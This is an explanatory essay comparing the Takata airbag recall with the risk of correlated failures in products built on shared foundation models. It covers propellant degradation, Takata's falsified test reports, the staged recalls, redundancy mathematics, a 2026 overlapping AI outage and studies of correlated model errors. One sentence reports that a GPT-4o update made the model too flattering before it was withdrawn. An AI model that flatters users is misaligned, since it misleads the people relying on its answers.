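# The Takata airbag recall as an analogy for systemic risk from foundation models

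## The Takata defect and why it is compared with faults in AI models

Takata was a Japanese manufacturer of seat belts and airbags. From 2000 it sold carmakers around the world a new airbag inflator that used ammonium nitrate in its propellant. An inflator is a metal canister in which propellant burns to produce the gas that fills the airbag. After years in a hot, damp climate, Takata's propellant can burn too fast, burst the canister and throw pieces of steel at the people in the car. The recall was the largest in automotive history. In the United States, it covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 carmakers, and 28 deaths had been confirmed by April 2026, according to Lumafield, a company that makes industrial CT scanners.

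The case resembles a risk from foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that serve as the base for many different products. A product or service that another company builds on such a model is called a downstream product. One foundation model may support both a bank's chat assistant and a hospital's note-taking tool, and a fault in it could affect both, much as one supplier's inflators were installed in both Hondas and BMWs. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several products or safeguards fail from one shared cause. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred uses will fail together once in ten thousand, but if a single hidden flaw causes both failures, they will fail together once in a hundred. Researchers have only begun to measure how often products built on the same AI model fail together.

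The closest published version of the comparison is in *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), which maps 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, with 356 links showing which depend on which. The paper uses the car industry to illustrate how such a map is useful. With one, people can trace a bad batch of brakes forward to recall every car built with them, or trace several faulty cars, perhaps of different makes, back to the part they share.

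Bommasani and colleagues were not confident that either would happen with AI. If someone had poisoned LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, it was unclear how the news would reach Stable Diffusion's developers, then the companies that had built on the model, and then the users. AI had no counterpart to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and no established channel for such news. The public often did not know which products depended on a given model.

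Replacing their example of brakes with Takata's inflators extends their argument, but it also makes the car industry look less like a model to copy. A bad batch of parts comes from a certain production line between certain dates, and an inspector can tell a bad part from a good one. Most of Takata's inflators left the factory as designed and passed inspection. Their defect was latent, meaning that it was present at sale but showed itself only years later. Finding its cause was also slow. The first ruptures on the road came in 2003 and 2004, but Takata still could not identify a root cause in June 2015, according to a minority staff report from that month printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Update on the Recalls of Defective Takata Air Bags* (2016).

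### Why Takata chose ammonium nitrate

Until the late 1990s most airbags ran on sodium azide, a highly toxic compound that turns only about 40 percent of its mass into gas. Takata replaced it first with a propellant based on strontium nitrate and then, in inflators produced from June 2000, with the ammonium nitrate mixture it called "2004". The new mixture turned 92 percent of its mass into gas, so an inflator could be smaller and lighter. Takata's American subsidiary, TK Holdings (2016), gave these reasons in a report its lawyers filed with NHTSA. According to Lumafield, ammonium nitrate was also much cheaper to produce than the tetrazole propellants that then led the market.

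Chemists knew the compound's main weakness. Solid ammonium nitrate changes between five crystal forms, and one of these changes happens at about 32°C, a temperature that a parked car crosses on any warm day. Each change alters the crystal's volume, and repeated changes may open tiny cracks in a pressed tablet, which give the flame more surface to burn. Takata's engineers added potassium nitrate to hold the crystal in one form. This worked, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology, a German laboratory that Takata later hired, found no loss of this stability in aged propellant.

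The engineers had also noted that moisture could affect how an ammonium nitrate propellant burns. According to TK Holdings, they concluded that they could deal with any such concerns, but they were wrong.

### From damp air to a burst canister

Several teams investigated the ruptures for different clients. Takata hired Fraunhofer, Honda hired the engineering consultancy Exponent, and ten carmakers together hired the rocket manufacturer Orbital ATK. Orbital ATK spent thirteen months examining more than fifty possible causes and contributors for its *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016). NHTSA retained a propellant chemist, Harold Blomquist, to review all of this work, and he found a general consensus on the sequence of events in his *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*. The agreement is some evidence that the account is correct, since the clients had financial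 interests in different answers.

The sequence starts when moisture gets past the inflator's seals. Orbital ATK found several possible leak paths in every inflator and worried most about the rubber O-ring in the passenger-side type. The crimp that closed the canister overlapped the place where the ring was supposed to seal, and at the largest diameter the drawings allowed, the ring might not be compressed at all. Many inflators exceeded that diameter. In 2013 the consultancy BakerRisk calculated that 0.2 grams of water could pass through an O-ring over eight hot, humid years. This could raise the water content of the roughly 30 grams of propellant in the inflator's smaller chamber from 0.2 percent to 0.9 percent by weight.

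For some years the water does little harm because the booster, a small charge of a different propellant that ignites the main one, absorbs most of it. The main propellant stays fairly dry until the booster holds about 2 percent water by weight. After that, the main propellant absorbs water faster, and on very hot days the booster releases some of its water. This is why heat and humidity together do more damage than either alone.

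Once the main propellant holds more than 0.1 to 0.2 percent water, daily temperature swings begin to change its structure. Small particles of ammonium nitrate merge into larger ones, a process similar to Ostwald ripening, and leave gaps where they used to be. Orbital ATK found no significant change in chemical composition after years in the field. The pressed wafers swell, however, and their density, calculated from their outer dimensions, falls. When the investigators measured density again with a gas that could enter the gaps, it barely changed, so the new space consisted mostly of connected pores open to gas from outside.

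Those pores can be fatal in a crash. A sound wafer burns from the outside inward, so its burning surface shrinks and the pressure in the canister rises and falls smoothly. In a porous wafer, hot gas gets inside and ignites the interior as well. In one test that Blomquist cites, the burning surface jumped 4.75-fold about 20 milliseconds after ignition.

Pressure then makes matters worse. Propellants follow a rule known as St. Robert's law:

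*r* = *aP*ⁿ

Here *r* is the burning rate, *P* the pressure and *a* a constant, and the exponent *n* sets how strongly the rate responds to pressure. For fresh Takata propellant near its highest normal pressure, *n* is about 0.5, so doubling the pressure makes it burn about 41 percent faster. Orbital ATK and Pennsylvania State University both found signs of a steeper response in low-density propellant. At an *n* of 0.8, the same doubling makes it burn 74 percent faster, and in Orbital ATK's simulations that was enough to reach bursting pressure. Faster burning makes more gas, which raises the pressure because the vents stay the same size. Pressure in a normal deployment peaks at around 40 megapascals. With damaged propellant it rises to between 80 and 100, and the steel ruptures.

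Orbital ATK looked for a weakness in the steel itself and found none. It knew of no canister that had burst while the pressure followed its normal curve.

### Age, climate and design

Orbital ATK concluded that these ruptures need three things at once: ammonium nitrate propellant without a desiccant (a drying agent, which Takata put into some later inflators), long exposure to repeated heat in the presence of moisture, and an inflator assembly that lets moisture in. Takata (2016) accepted much the same explanation and described "a decade-scale moisture migration into the inflator".

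Exponent modeled this sequence on a computer. The model added up all the moisture that moved in and out of the air space around the propellant, as a percentage of the propellant's weight. In burn tests, propellant burned abnormally once this total reached 8 percent. Exponent could then use local weather data to estimate how long an inflator in a given city would take to reach that level.

| City | Years until the risk of rupture begins |
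|---|---|
| Miami | 8.3 |
| Houston | 9.0 |
| Phoenix | 11.8 |
| Washington, DC | 12.6 |
| Detroit | 14.5 |
| Denver | 19.1 |

The model did well on the only available check, since ruptures among inflators from the most humid region first appeared in year nine. But Exponent had run it for the inflator type with the worst record, and the results depend on how dry the propellant was initially. Miami's figure drops to 6.4 years under the looser moisture limit that Takata used in earlier years. Blomquist wanted to see more of how the model worked but still judged it sound enough to use, with an overall range of six to twenty-five years.

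When inflators taken from cars on the road were test-fired, their failure rates varied widely by region, car model and position in the car. For one car model in Florida, Orbital ATK reported 45 failures in 544 tests from Miami-Dade County (8.3 percent) and 3 in 192 from Duval County, in the north of the state (1.6 percent). One version of the passenger inflator failed in 188 of 6,452 tests when it came from one car model and in none of 9,264 when it came from another. Differences in age explain some of that gap, but Fraunhofer also suspected the car itself, for instance how tightly the dashboard enclosed the airbag. Overall, passenger inflators failed about ten times as often as driver inflators.

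Inflators with the same defect therefore failed at different times. Two identical inflators made on the same day could become dangerous ten years apart, and those in Denver would have seemed fine while those in Miami were killing people.

### The manufacturing errors behind the first recalls

When three inflators ruptured in 2007, Takata first suspected a bad batch rather than its propellant, because all three came from about two weeks of production in the autumn of 2000. According to TK Holdings, investigators then found low-density propellant wafers and traced them to the Stokes press, a hand-controlled machine from the 1960s. When passenger inflators began to rupture too, investigators found that operators could switch off a newer press's function for rejecting badly compressed wafers. They also suspected that wafers had absorbed moisture when workers left them on the assembly line over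 weekends.

Most of these problems were real. Blomquist calls the affected inflators the "alpha" population, and they were more dangerous than the others. Lumafield puts the chance of rupture at about 50 percent per deployment for an early group in Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003. But each explanation was convincing enough to end the investigation. Each gave a range of production dates, and until 2013 every known rupture of the original driver inflator fell within a range that a recall already covered or soon would.

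In August 2013, an inflator ruptured in Florida. Takata had made it in January 2005, long after retiring the Stokes press, and the inflator's production records showed normal density and moisture. More cases followed, which Takata called "beta" events. Blomquist found that these inflators generally had no known manufacturing defects. All were at least about seven and a half years old when they ruptured. He wrote that every inflator of the same design was suspect because nobody could tell which installed ones were safe. NHTSA agreed and concluded that all of Takata's frontal inflators without a desiccant would have to be removed before they degraded too far.

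The manufacturing and design faults cannot be completely separated. An oversized crimp, which is a manufacturing error, speeds up the propellant's ageing, and in 2015 Fraunhofer still listed manufacturing variability as a contributing factor. But better manufacturing would only have slowed the ageing, because the design let moisture reach a propellant that could not tolerate it.

### Why the fault spread and stayed hidden

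Takata's airbags spread in large part because they were cheaper. In the late 1990s General Motors asked its airbag supplier, the Swedish-American company Autoliv, to match Takata's cheaper design or risk losing the business. Autoliv's scientists studied the Takata airbag and found that it used ammonium nitrate. SupplyChainBrain quotes Robert Taylor, then Autoliv's head chemist: "We just said, 'No, we can't do it.'" Lumafield reports that Linda Rink, a former senior scientist at Autoliv, estimated Takata's inflators were about 30 percent cheaper. General Motors and other carmakers switched to Takata. Estimates of Takata's eventual share of the world airbag market range from a fifth (Ueki, *Study on the recall of Takata airbags*) to almost a third (Fortune, 2016).

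Those customers relied largely on Takata's own reports for information about the inflators. Before mass production, a supplier tests its product against the carmaker's specification and sends the carmaker a validation report. In 2000, Takata's new inflators failed some of these tests, and a few ruptured. TK Holdings conceded in 2016 that the final reports to customers left out the failures or contained substituted or altered results. Honda was Takata's largest airbag customer and owned about 1.2 percent of its shares, but by Lumafield's account it had no independent view of the inflators and seems to have taken the reports at face value.

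Takata did not act on internal warnings. Kevin Fitzgerald, an engineering manager who later became a vice president, says he commissioned an internal report on the propellant's integrity. He says the report called for an official effort to fix the problem and that the company handed it back. This is one person's account, but he gave the report to federal investigators when he resigned in 2014. The minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found signs of serious quality lapses from as early as 2001, and internal emails suggesting that Takata had halted global safety audits for financial reasons.

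In January 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud over its false reporting. Employees had altered or left out failing test data in reports to carmakers and deleted records of ruptures. In at least one case they gave failed units new barcodes so that nobody could track them. Lumafield, citing the Justice Department's papers, describes the falsification as systematic. Takata agreed to pay $1 billion: $850 million for the carmakers, $125 million for people harmed by the inflators and a $25 million fine. Prosecutors also charged three executives with hiding the defect from about 2000 onward. All three are in Japan, and none had stood trial by April 2026.

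TK Holdings says that honest reports would not have exposed the ageing defect. It blames the test failures of 2000 on the way Takata milled one ingredient, a practice it changed that autumn, and says that the carmakers' tests could not have predicted the effects of years of heat and humidity. The company was under criminal investigation and had an interest in saying so, but independent evidence supports its claim about the carmakers' tests. Takata had tested the propellant harder than its customers required, with up to 816 hours at 107°C instead of the usual 400, and 305 cycles of heat and cold instead of the usual 200. These were the wrong tests because, as Blomquist explains, heat alone dries the propellant out, and the cold air that returns in the standard cycles carries almost no water. Even in 2015, when Fraunhofer knew what it was looking for, its accelerated cycles produced pores near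 the surface of the wafers but not in the core, where inflators from real cars had them.

If Takata had reported honestly, the carmakers would still have learned that some of these inflators had burst during testing before full production began. That ought to have been enough to make a carmaker run its own tests.

Safety Research & Strategies' *Who Are the Victims of Takata's Fraud?* calls the carmakers Takata's co-conspirators and argues that the industry knew by the late 1990s that ammonium nitrate was a risky choice and bought it anyway to save money. The firm's founder, Sean Kane, told Fortune that Honda had been Takata's "enabler" and had known enough to warn the industry years before NHTSA stepped in. Honda denies withholding anything and says it shared all its findings with federal regulators. "Co-conspirators" goes further than the guilty plea, which treats the carmakers as victims.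 But General Motors, at least, had seen its existing supplier give up the business rather than make ammonium nitrate inflators.

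## How NHTSA and the carmakers handled the recall

In the United States the carmaker runs a recall and NHTSA oversees it. A carmaker that learns of a safety defect must report it to the agency, write to the owners and repair their cars for free. NHTSA can investigate, demand documents and fine companies that withhold them. It can also order a recall when a company refuses to start one, though it seldom has to. The agency therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it, and for years Takata and Honda attributed the ruptures to bad batches.

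### Recalls by batch and by region

Honda began the first recall in November 2008 with about 4,000 cars from the 2001 model year and added about 440,000 more the following summer. In November 2009, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why the first recall had been so small. It closed the inquiry in May 2010 because it had found too little information to suggest that Honda had acted late. The agency had asked about the timing and scope of Honda's recalls and left Takata to determine the cause of the ruptures.

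Two more Honda recalls followed in 2010 and 2011. In 2013 Toyota and other carmakers began recalling passenger inflators. Toyota had to widen its recall to 2.27 million vehicles worldwide in June 2014 because it had missed some inflators the first time. According to Claims Journal's *Toyota Recalls 2.27M Cars for Airbag Defect* (2014), Toyota missed them because the supplier had given it incomplete serial numbers.

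NHTSA opened a formal investigation on 11 June 2014. By then Takata suspected humidity, and the carmakers responded with regional campaigns, mainly in Florida, Puerto Rico, Hawaii and the US Virgin Islands. Concentrating on these places made sense while parts were short, but leaving everyone else out was harder to justify, since people move and sell their cars across state lines. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had campaigned against geographic recalls since at least 2003, when it mocked NHTSA's reasoning in a paper titled "It's Not Hot in Death Valley and It Doesn't Snow Hard In Buffalo". The group's *Takata Page Backup 11/21/14* (2014) lists a letter it sent to NHTSA in December 2011, two and a half years before the investigation, about Honda's inflator recalls.

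The regional approach lasted about five months for driver airbags. On 18 November 2014, after a driver inflator ruptured in North Carolina, outside the humid region, the Department of Transportation called for a national recall of that type. Takata resisted, then agreed in May 2015 to declare its inflators defective.

### The consent order and the priority groups

On 3 November 2015 Takata signed a consent order, a settlement that NHTSA could enforce. Takata agreed to pay $70 million, with another $130 million due if it broke the terms, and to phase out its ammonium nitrate inflators. It also had to pay for an independent monitor, the lawyer John Buretta, to check its compliance and help NHTSA oversee the repairs. An amendment of 4 May 2016 added an estimated 35 to 40 million inflators to the recalls, which would eventually cover every frontal inflator without a desiccant.

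On the same day as the original order, NHTSA used its legal power to speed up recall repairs, which it had never done before. The law allows this when delay could cause serious injury or death and more parts suppliers or repair shops could shorten the wait. The resulting coordinated remedy programme put the carmakers' separate recalls on a common timetable. NHTSA divided the country into three climate zones and brought in the oldest cars first. Zone A covers the hot and humid states and territories, including Florida, Texas and California. Zone B is a middle band that includes Arizona and Virginia, and Zone C covers the coolest states.

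| Date of Takata's defect filing | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 2011 and older | 2008 and older | 2004 and older |
| December 2016 | 2012 and older | 2009 and older | 2008 and older |
| December 2017 | 2013 and older | 2010 and older | 2009 and older |
| December 2018 | all remaining | all remaining | all remaining |
| December 2019 | similar Takata replacements | similar Takata replacements | similar Takata replacements |

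The years in the first three rows are model years, so in May 2016 the youngest cars under recall were about five years old in Zone A, eight in Zone B and twelve in Zone C. By Exponent's estimates for Miami, Phoenix and Detroit, this left a margin of about three years in each zone before the risk of rupture began. Under the looser moisture limit that Takata had once used, Miami's margin shrinks to just over a year.

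Owners could receive a recall notice before their dealer had the replacement part, so NHTSA sorted the cars into twelve priority groups, mostly by age and location, and set a deadline for carmakers to have enough parts for each group. The deadlines ran from 31 March 2016 for Group 1 to 30 September 2020 for Group 12. The agency also contacted the parts makers to check that they had enough capacity and that carmakers were placing orders.

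This left millions of people driving cars with a known defect while they waited. NHTSA advised most of them to leave the airbag connected, arguing that it was still far more likely to protect someone in a crash than to injure them. That advice was reasonable for most of the recalled cars but wrong for the oldest "alpha" inflators in Hondas and Acuras, and NHTSA told owners of certain 2001–2003 models to drive only to the dealer.

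### Replacements that needed replacing

Some new inflators came from Takata's rivals, including Autoliv, which had refused to make ammonium nitrate inflators in the 1990s. Switching suppliers took time because an inflator has to suit both the airbag and the car. BMW's supplier developed an alternative inflator for one driver airbag, but it failed testing in 2016. NHTSA's *Vehicles Affected* records that the agency then gave BMW until 31 August of that year to secure enough parts.

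Takata supplied many of the replacements, and some had the same propellant as the originals and no desiccant. NHTSA called these "like for like" parts. They would deteriorate in the same way as the originals, but they were new, so the aging started over. NHTSA told owners to accept these parts as an interim repair. Those owners were still entitled to a permanent repair later, but the agency then gave their cars lower priority for it than cars that had received no replacement.

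Toyota applied the same reasoning to new cars. In 2016 it acknowledged that its dealers might still have unsold cars with non-desiccated Takata inflators, including 2015 and 2016 4Runners. These were not yet under recall because NHTSA considered the risk acceptable until the inflators had aged. NHTSA was right about the chemistry, but its approach added cars to a recall that was already short of parts.

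Carmakers recalled many cars for a second repair. In 2019, Honda recalled about 1.6 million cars to remove non-desiccated Takata inflators that dealers had installed during earlier recalls or that had come with replacement airbag assemblies. Toyota's filing with NHTSA that year, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-741*, covers 928,220 vehicles with like-for-like replacement parts. Toyota had already recalled about 65,000 such cars in December 2018, offering inflators from another supplier (Fortune, 2018).

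Some replacement inflators with a desiccant were also defective. In March 2019 Honda recalled about 1.1 million cars that had been repaired with a desiccated Takata driver airbag inflator. Takata had made errors in manufacturing this type, and Honda knew of one injury. A car's model and year no longer showed which inflator it contained, so Honda had to search its dealers' warranty, repair and parts records to find the affected cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-182*.

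Replacing a Takata airbag with another manufacturer's could introduce a new fault. Associated Press' *Toyota recalls air bags that may not inflate properly* reports that Toyota recalled 191,000 Corollas and Matrixes in North America and Japan because the airbags it had installed in place of Takata's might not unfold properly in high temperatures.

### How many inflators the carmakers replaced

By December 2016, eight years after the first recall, carmakers had repaired about 12.5 million inflators. That was 27 percent of the roughly 46 million then under recall and 18 percent of the roughly 69 million that the recalls were due to cover by 2019. By late 2018, about 50 million inflators were under recall and about two thirds had been repaired, leaving 16.7 million unrepaired. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reported that about 50 million of 67 million inflators, or three quarters,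 had been repaired or otherwise accounted for.

The backlog had barely changed in those last two years, going from 16.7 million to about 17 million, because new recalls were added as fast as dealers finished old ones. "Accounted for" also includes inflators that nobody replaced. Carmakers made 7.5 million repairs in 2019 and nearly 5 million in 2020. Added to the 2018 total, these come to roughly 46 million. Much of the gap between that and 50 million is probably inflators in cars that owners had scrapped or exported.

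The latest firm total dates from January 2021. NHTSA's more recent charts track "net air bags remaining" and can also exclude inflators whose owners refused the repair or never answered, once the agency approves a carmaker's request. NHTSA added those categories in 2022. They help carmakers focus on owners they can still reach, but they also allow an inflator to be removed from the backlog while it is still in a car on the road.

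Repair rates differed widely between carmakers. By December 2020, thirteen of the nineteen had completed at least 70 percent of their repairs, and only one had passed 90 percent. A shortage of parts slowed repairs at first, but later the difficulty was persuading owners to bring their cars in. Many of the cars were old, and a carmaker may have no current address for someone who bought one second-hand.

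More owners got repairs when the recall letter came from someone other than the carmaker. Motor vehicle departments in eighteen states wrote to owners under their own logos, and the rate of new repairs afterwards roughly tripled on average. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) describes a separate trial in which an insurance company's letters achieved seventeen times the repair completion expected from ordinary recall mail. NHTSA and the monitor also sent people door to door. The organisations running the campaigns reported these results themselves, and a large percentage gain can start from a very low base, but the pattern appeared in several places.

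After a second driver died in a 2006 Ford Ranger, Ford told owners in early 2018 to stop driving these pickups, and the share repaired rose from 6 percent to 82 percent within the year. Ford and Mazda, which sold a version of the same truck, also offered towing and a loan vehicle. Because the warning and the easier repair came together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the increase.

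Some owners never brought their cars in for repair, despite the risk. Honda found that inflators in the laboratory tests behind its 2016 warning had been recalled between 2008 and 2011 but never repaired. When Honda issued a formal "do not drive" warning in February 2023, 8,200 cars with alpha inflators were still unrepaired, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*. Honda had parts for every recalled model by this time, according to its *Takata Airbag Inflator Recall Fact Sheet* (2024), so a shortage was not preventing repairs.

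In the United States, 28 deaths have been confirmed and at least 400 people have reported injuries. The confirmed death toll was 16 in January 2020, when the last of Takata's non-desiccated inflators came under recall, and 18 a year later. Twelve of the 28 deaths were therefore confirmed after the recalls had reached their full extent. At least 20 of the 28 people died in Hondas.

The figure of 67 million counts inflators, although some news reports give it as vehicles. Many cars have two inflators. In December 2019, 56 million inflators were under recall in 41 million vehicles. At that ratio, 67 million inflators would be in about 49 million vehicles.

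### The Inspector General's audit

In July 2018, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General criticised NHTSA's handling of recalls in an audit titled *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight*. The auditors found that the agency did not verify the completion rates that carmakers reported, although it had the authority to do so. It also lacked adequate procedures for judging whether a recall covered enough cars and whether the proposed repair would work.

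In its own account of the Takata recalls, NHTSA emphasises that it supervised them closely, reviewing owner letters, monitoring each carmaker's repair rate, questioning carmakers about their outreach and checking the safety of replacement parts. This account and the audit can both be true, because the audit dealt with the agency's routine procedures, while the Takata programme was an exception with its own court-style order, timetable and monitor. But the early Takata recalls went through the routine system, and the weakness the auditors found in judging a recall's scope was the one that mattered most between 2008 and 2014.

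### Takata's bankruptcy and the inflators with a desiccant

Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017 and sold most of its business the next year to a competitor now called Joyson Safety Systems. A small successor, TK Global, kept responsibility for the ammonium nitrate inflators. The carmakers still had to finish the recalls, because their duty to owners did not depend on Takata's survival.

The consent order exempted most inflators with a desiccant from recall, on condition that Takata prove them safe by the end of 2019. In 2017, when testing led to a recall of 2.7 million of these inflators, NHTSA warned that the rest would also face recall without that proof. TK Global took over the research and, in a summary that NHTSA published, defined safety as the absence of age-related damage severe enough to cause a rupture. In 2020 NHTSA decided to keep monitoring the inflators rather than order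 a general recall, and in 2021 it opened an investigation covering about 30 million vehicles.

In November 2026 that monitoring led Honda and Toyota to announce a recall of about 1.6 million vehicles to replace inflators that contained a desiccant. None of these inflators had ruptured. The carmakers acted on early signs of degradation and on independent groups' simulations of how the inflators would age, according to *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. All 28 confirmed US deaths had involved inflators without a desiccant.

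The total combines 810,592 Hondas in the United States with about 790,000 Toyotas worldwide. Of those Toyotas, 314,029 are in the United States, so the American total is about 1.12 million. Honda limited its recall to cars sold or registered in fourteen states and territories, and Reuters's list of them matches NHTSA's Zone A exactly. The order of recall again depended on climate, but this time no one had yet been hurt.

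Some of the inflators in Toyota's recall may have been installed as repairs in an earlier one. WFTV's *Recall alert* (2026) and Daily Voice's *314K+ Toyota, Lexus Vehicles Recalled Over Air Bag Inflators* (2026) both report that the affected parts were either original or replacements from an earlier recall. The recall includes Corollas from 2003 to 2008, which are also on NHTSA's list of cars in the earlier recalls. A desiccated inflator in one of these Corollas is therefore probably a replacement, and if so, the car is now due for at least its third inflator.

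Honda's case looks different, though neither carmaker's published figures are enough to be certain. The new recall covers 2013 Accords and 2012–2013 Civics and CR-Vs. NHTSA's list of earlier Takata recalls stops at the 2012 Accord and the 2011 Civic and CR-V, which suggests that these newer cars still have their original inflators. The new recall also covers 2013 Acura ILX and RDX models that appear on the earlier list, and those could have either original or replacement inflators.

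Record-keeping had improved since Toyota's trouble with serial numbers in 2014. Potter notes in *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* that the new recall includes exactly one 2011 Lexus IS250. However, owners would be warned before replacement parts were ready. ABC News' *Honda recalling more than 810,000 vehicles due to airbag inflator issue* (2026) reports that Honda would send interim letters from 18 December and a second letter when the final repair was ready. Toyota expected its replacement inflators by early 2027, and other carmakers were still testing theirs.

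## Whether products built on the same AI model fail together

Nineteen carmakers had to recall vehicles because they had all bought airbags from one supplier. Suppose that 100 products each have a 1 percent chance of a serious defect. If every product uses its own parts and the defects arise independently, the expected number of defective products is one. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.3 percent. Now suppose that each product still has a 1 percent chance of a serious defect, but the defect can come only from one part that they all share. The expected number is still one, but there is a 99 percent chance that no product is defective and a 1 percent chance that all 100 are.

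Sharing a model changes the spread of outcomes but not the average number of failures. The spread matters because some harms grow faster than the number of failures. A company that recalls one product can usually find replacement parts, and its customers can buy from a rival in the meantime. If every company's product has the same defect, the companies compete for the same parts, as the carmakers did, and customers have no unaffected rival to buy from.

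Sharing a part may also lower the 1 percent chance of a defect. A hundred companies that share a part could pool the budgets they would otherwise spend testing their own parts separately. If pooled testing cut the chance of a defect to 0.2 percent, the expected number of defective products would fall to 0.2, though all hundred would still fail together one time in 500. But companies do not pool their tests automatically, and Takata's customers did so only after inflators had ruptured.

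### A product and its backup

Companies often protect themselves with a second system. A bank might have one AI model check another's answers, or switch to a second provider when the first goes down. Reliability engineers estimate the value of such a backup with the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming and describes as still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508. It divides a component's failures into those that happen independently and those that hit the whole group at once. β is the fraction that hit the whole group. If two components each fail with probability *p*, then

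P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers two independent failures that coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both products fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. If the products failed independently, it would be 0.0001.

| β | Chance that both fail (*p* = 0.01) | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | same |
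| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 50 times |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100 times |

At β = 0.1, adding a third component lowers the chance of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because in the model a shared event disables every copy. If the components failed independently, the third would lower it from 0.0001 to 0.000001.

For well-designed redundant equipment, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others, is usually between 1 and 10 percent. It rises when the components share a design, an environment or maintenance. The Takata driver and passenger inflators in one car shared a propellant and a climate.

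No standard value of β exists for AI models, and it probably depends on how the model fails. If a model stops responding, every product that depends on it loses service at once. A model can instead keep responding but give wrong answers, as GPT-4o did in 2025 until OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. Wrong answers do harm only if the product passes them on. A model can also contain a latent defect, as Takata's inflators did.

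### Lost service on 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, three competing services, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok, all failed for some users during the same few hours. AI services often have outages, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three to go down together. The times below are from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

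| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | routing error |

No company published a common cause. Claude's and Grok's problems, which began seven minutes apart, are plausibly linked. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic had agreed in May to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, as Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records. "Infrastructure issue" could include the loss of a rented data centre, but Anthropic did not say which supplier was involved, and ITPro reports that it also relies on infrastructure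 from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the other two. Some users suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded it, which would make its outage a consequence of theirs rather than a common-mode failure. OpenAI attributed the outage to the routing error. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which many online services depend on, had reported no major incidents when journalists checked. The outages therefore show that three services can go down at the same time, but not that they shared a fault.

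The cause made little difference to users that morning. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, points out that the usual precaution, a second provider, did not work. But the cause affects what a company should do next. If the timing was a coincidence, a second provider is still good protection on most days. If two providers failed because they shared a data centre, their customers need a backup that runs somewhere else.

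The clearer case of shared failure that day was within Anthropic's own service. The errors affected its API, which other companies' products use to access Claude. Products that called the affected models faced the same errors at the same time, even if they looked different to users.

### Wrong answers from different models

Researchers have studied wrong answers more than outages, mostly by comparing different models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine commercial systems between 2020 and 2022, before large language models were common in products. Three systems performed each of three tasks: reading emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text was positive or negative. In all eleven datasets, the three systems all got the same item wrong more often than they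 would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken commands, their error rates were 22, 26 and 47 percent. If those errors were independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent.

Improving a system did little for the people whom every system failed. When one of the three systems improved from one year to the next, on average only 10 percent of its gains were on items that the other two had got wrong, although such items made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed.

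Shared training data or components could explain this, but the study could not test that. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team knew nothing about the training data or models behind the commercial systems. People can also make errors on the same cases without sharing software. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists, the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'.

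Programs written by different people can also fail together. In an experiment recounted in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in the programs' failures.

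*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

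Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and Kim and colleagues' measure treats them all alike.

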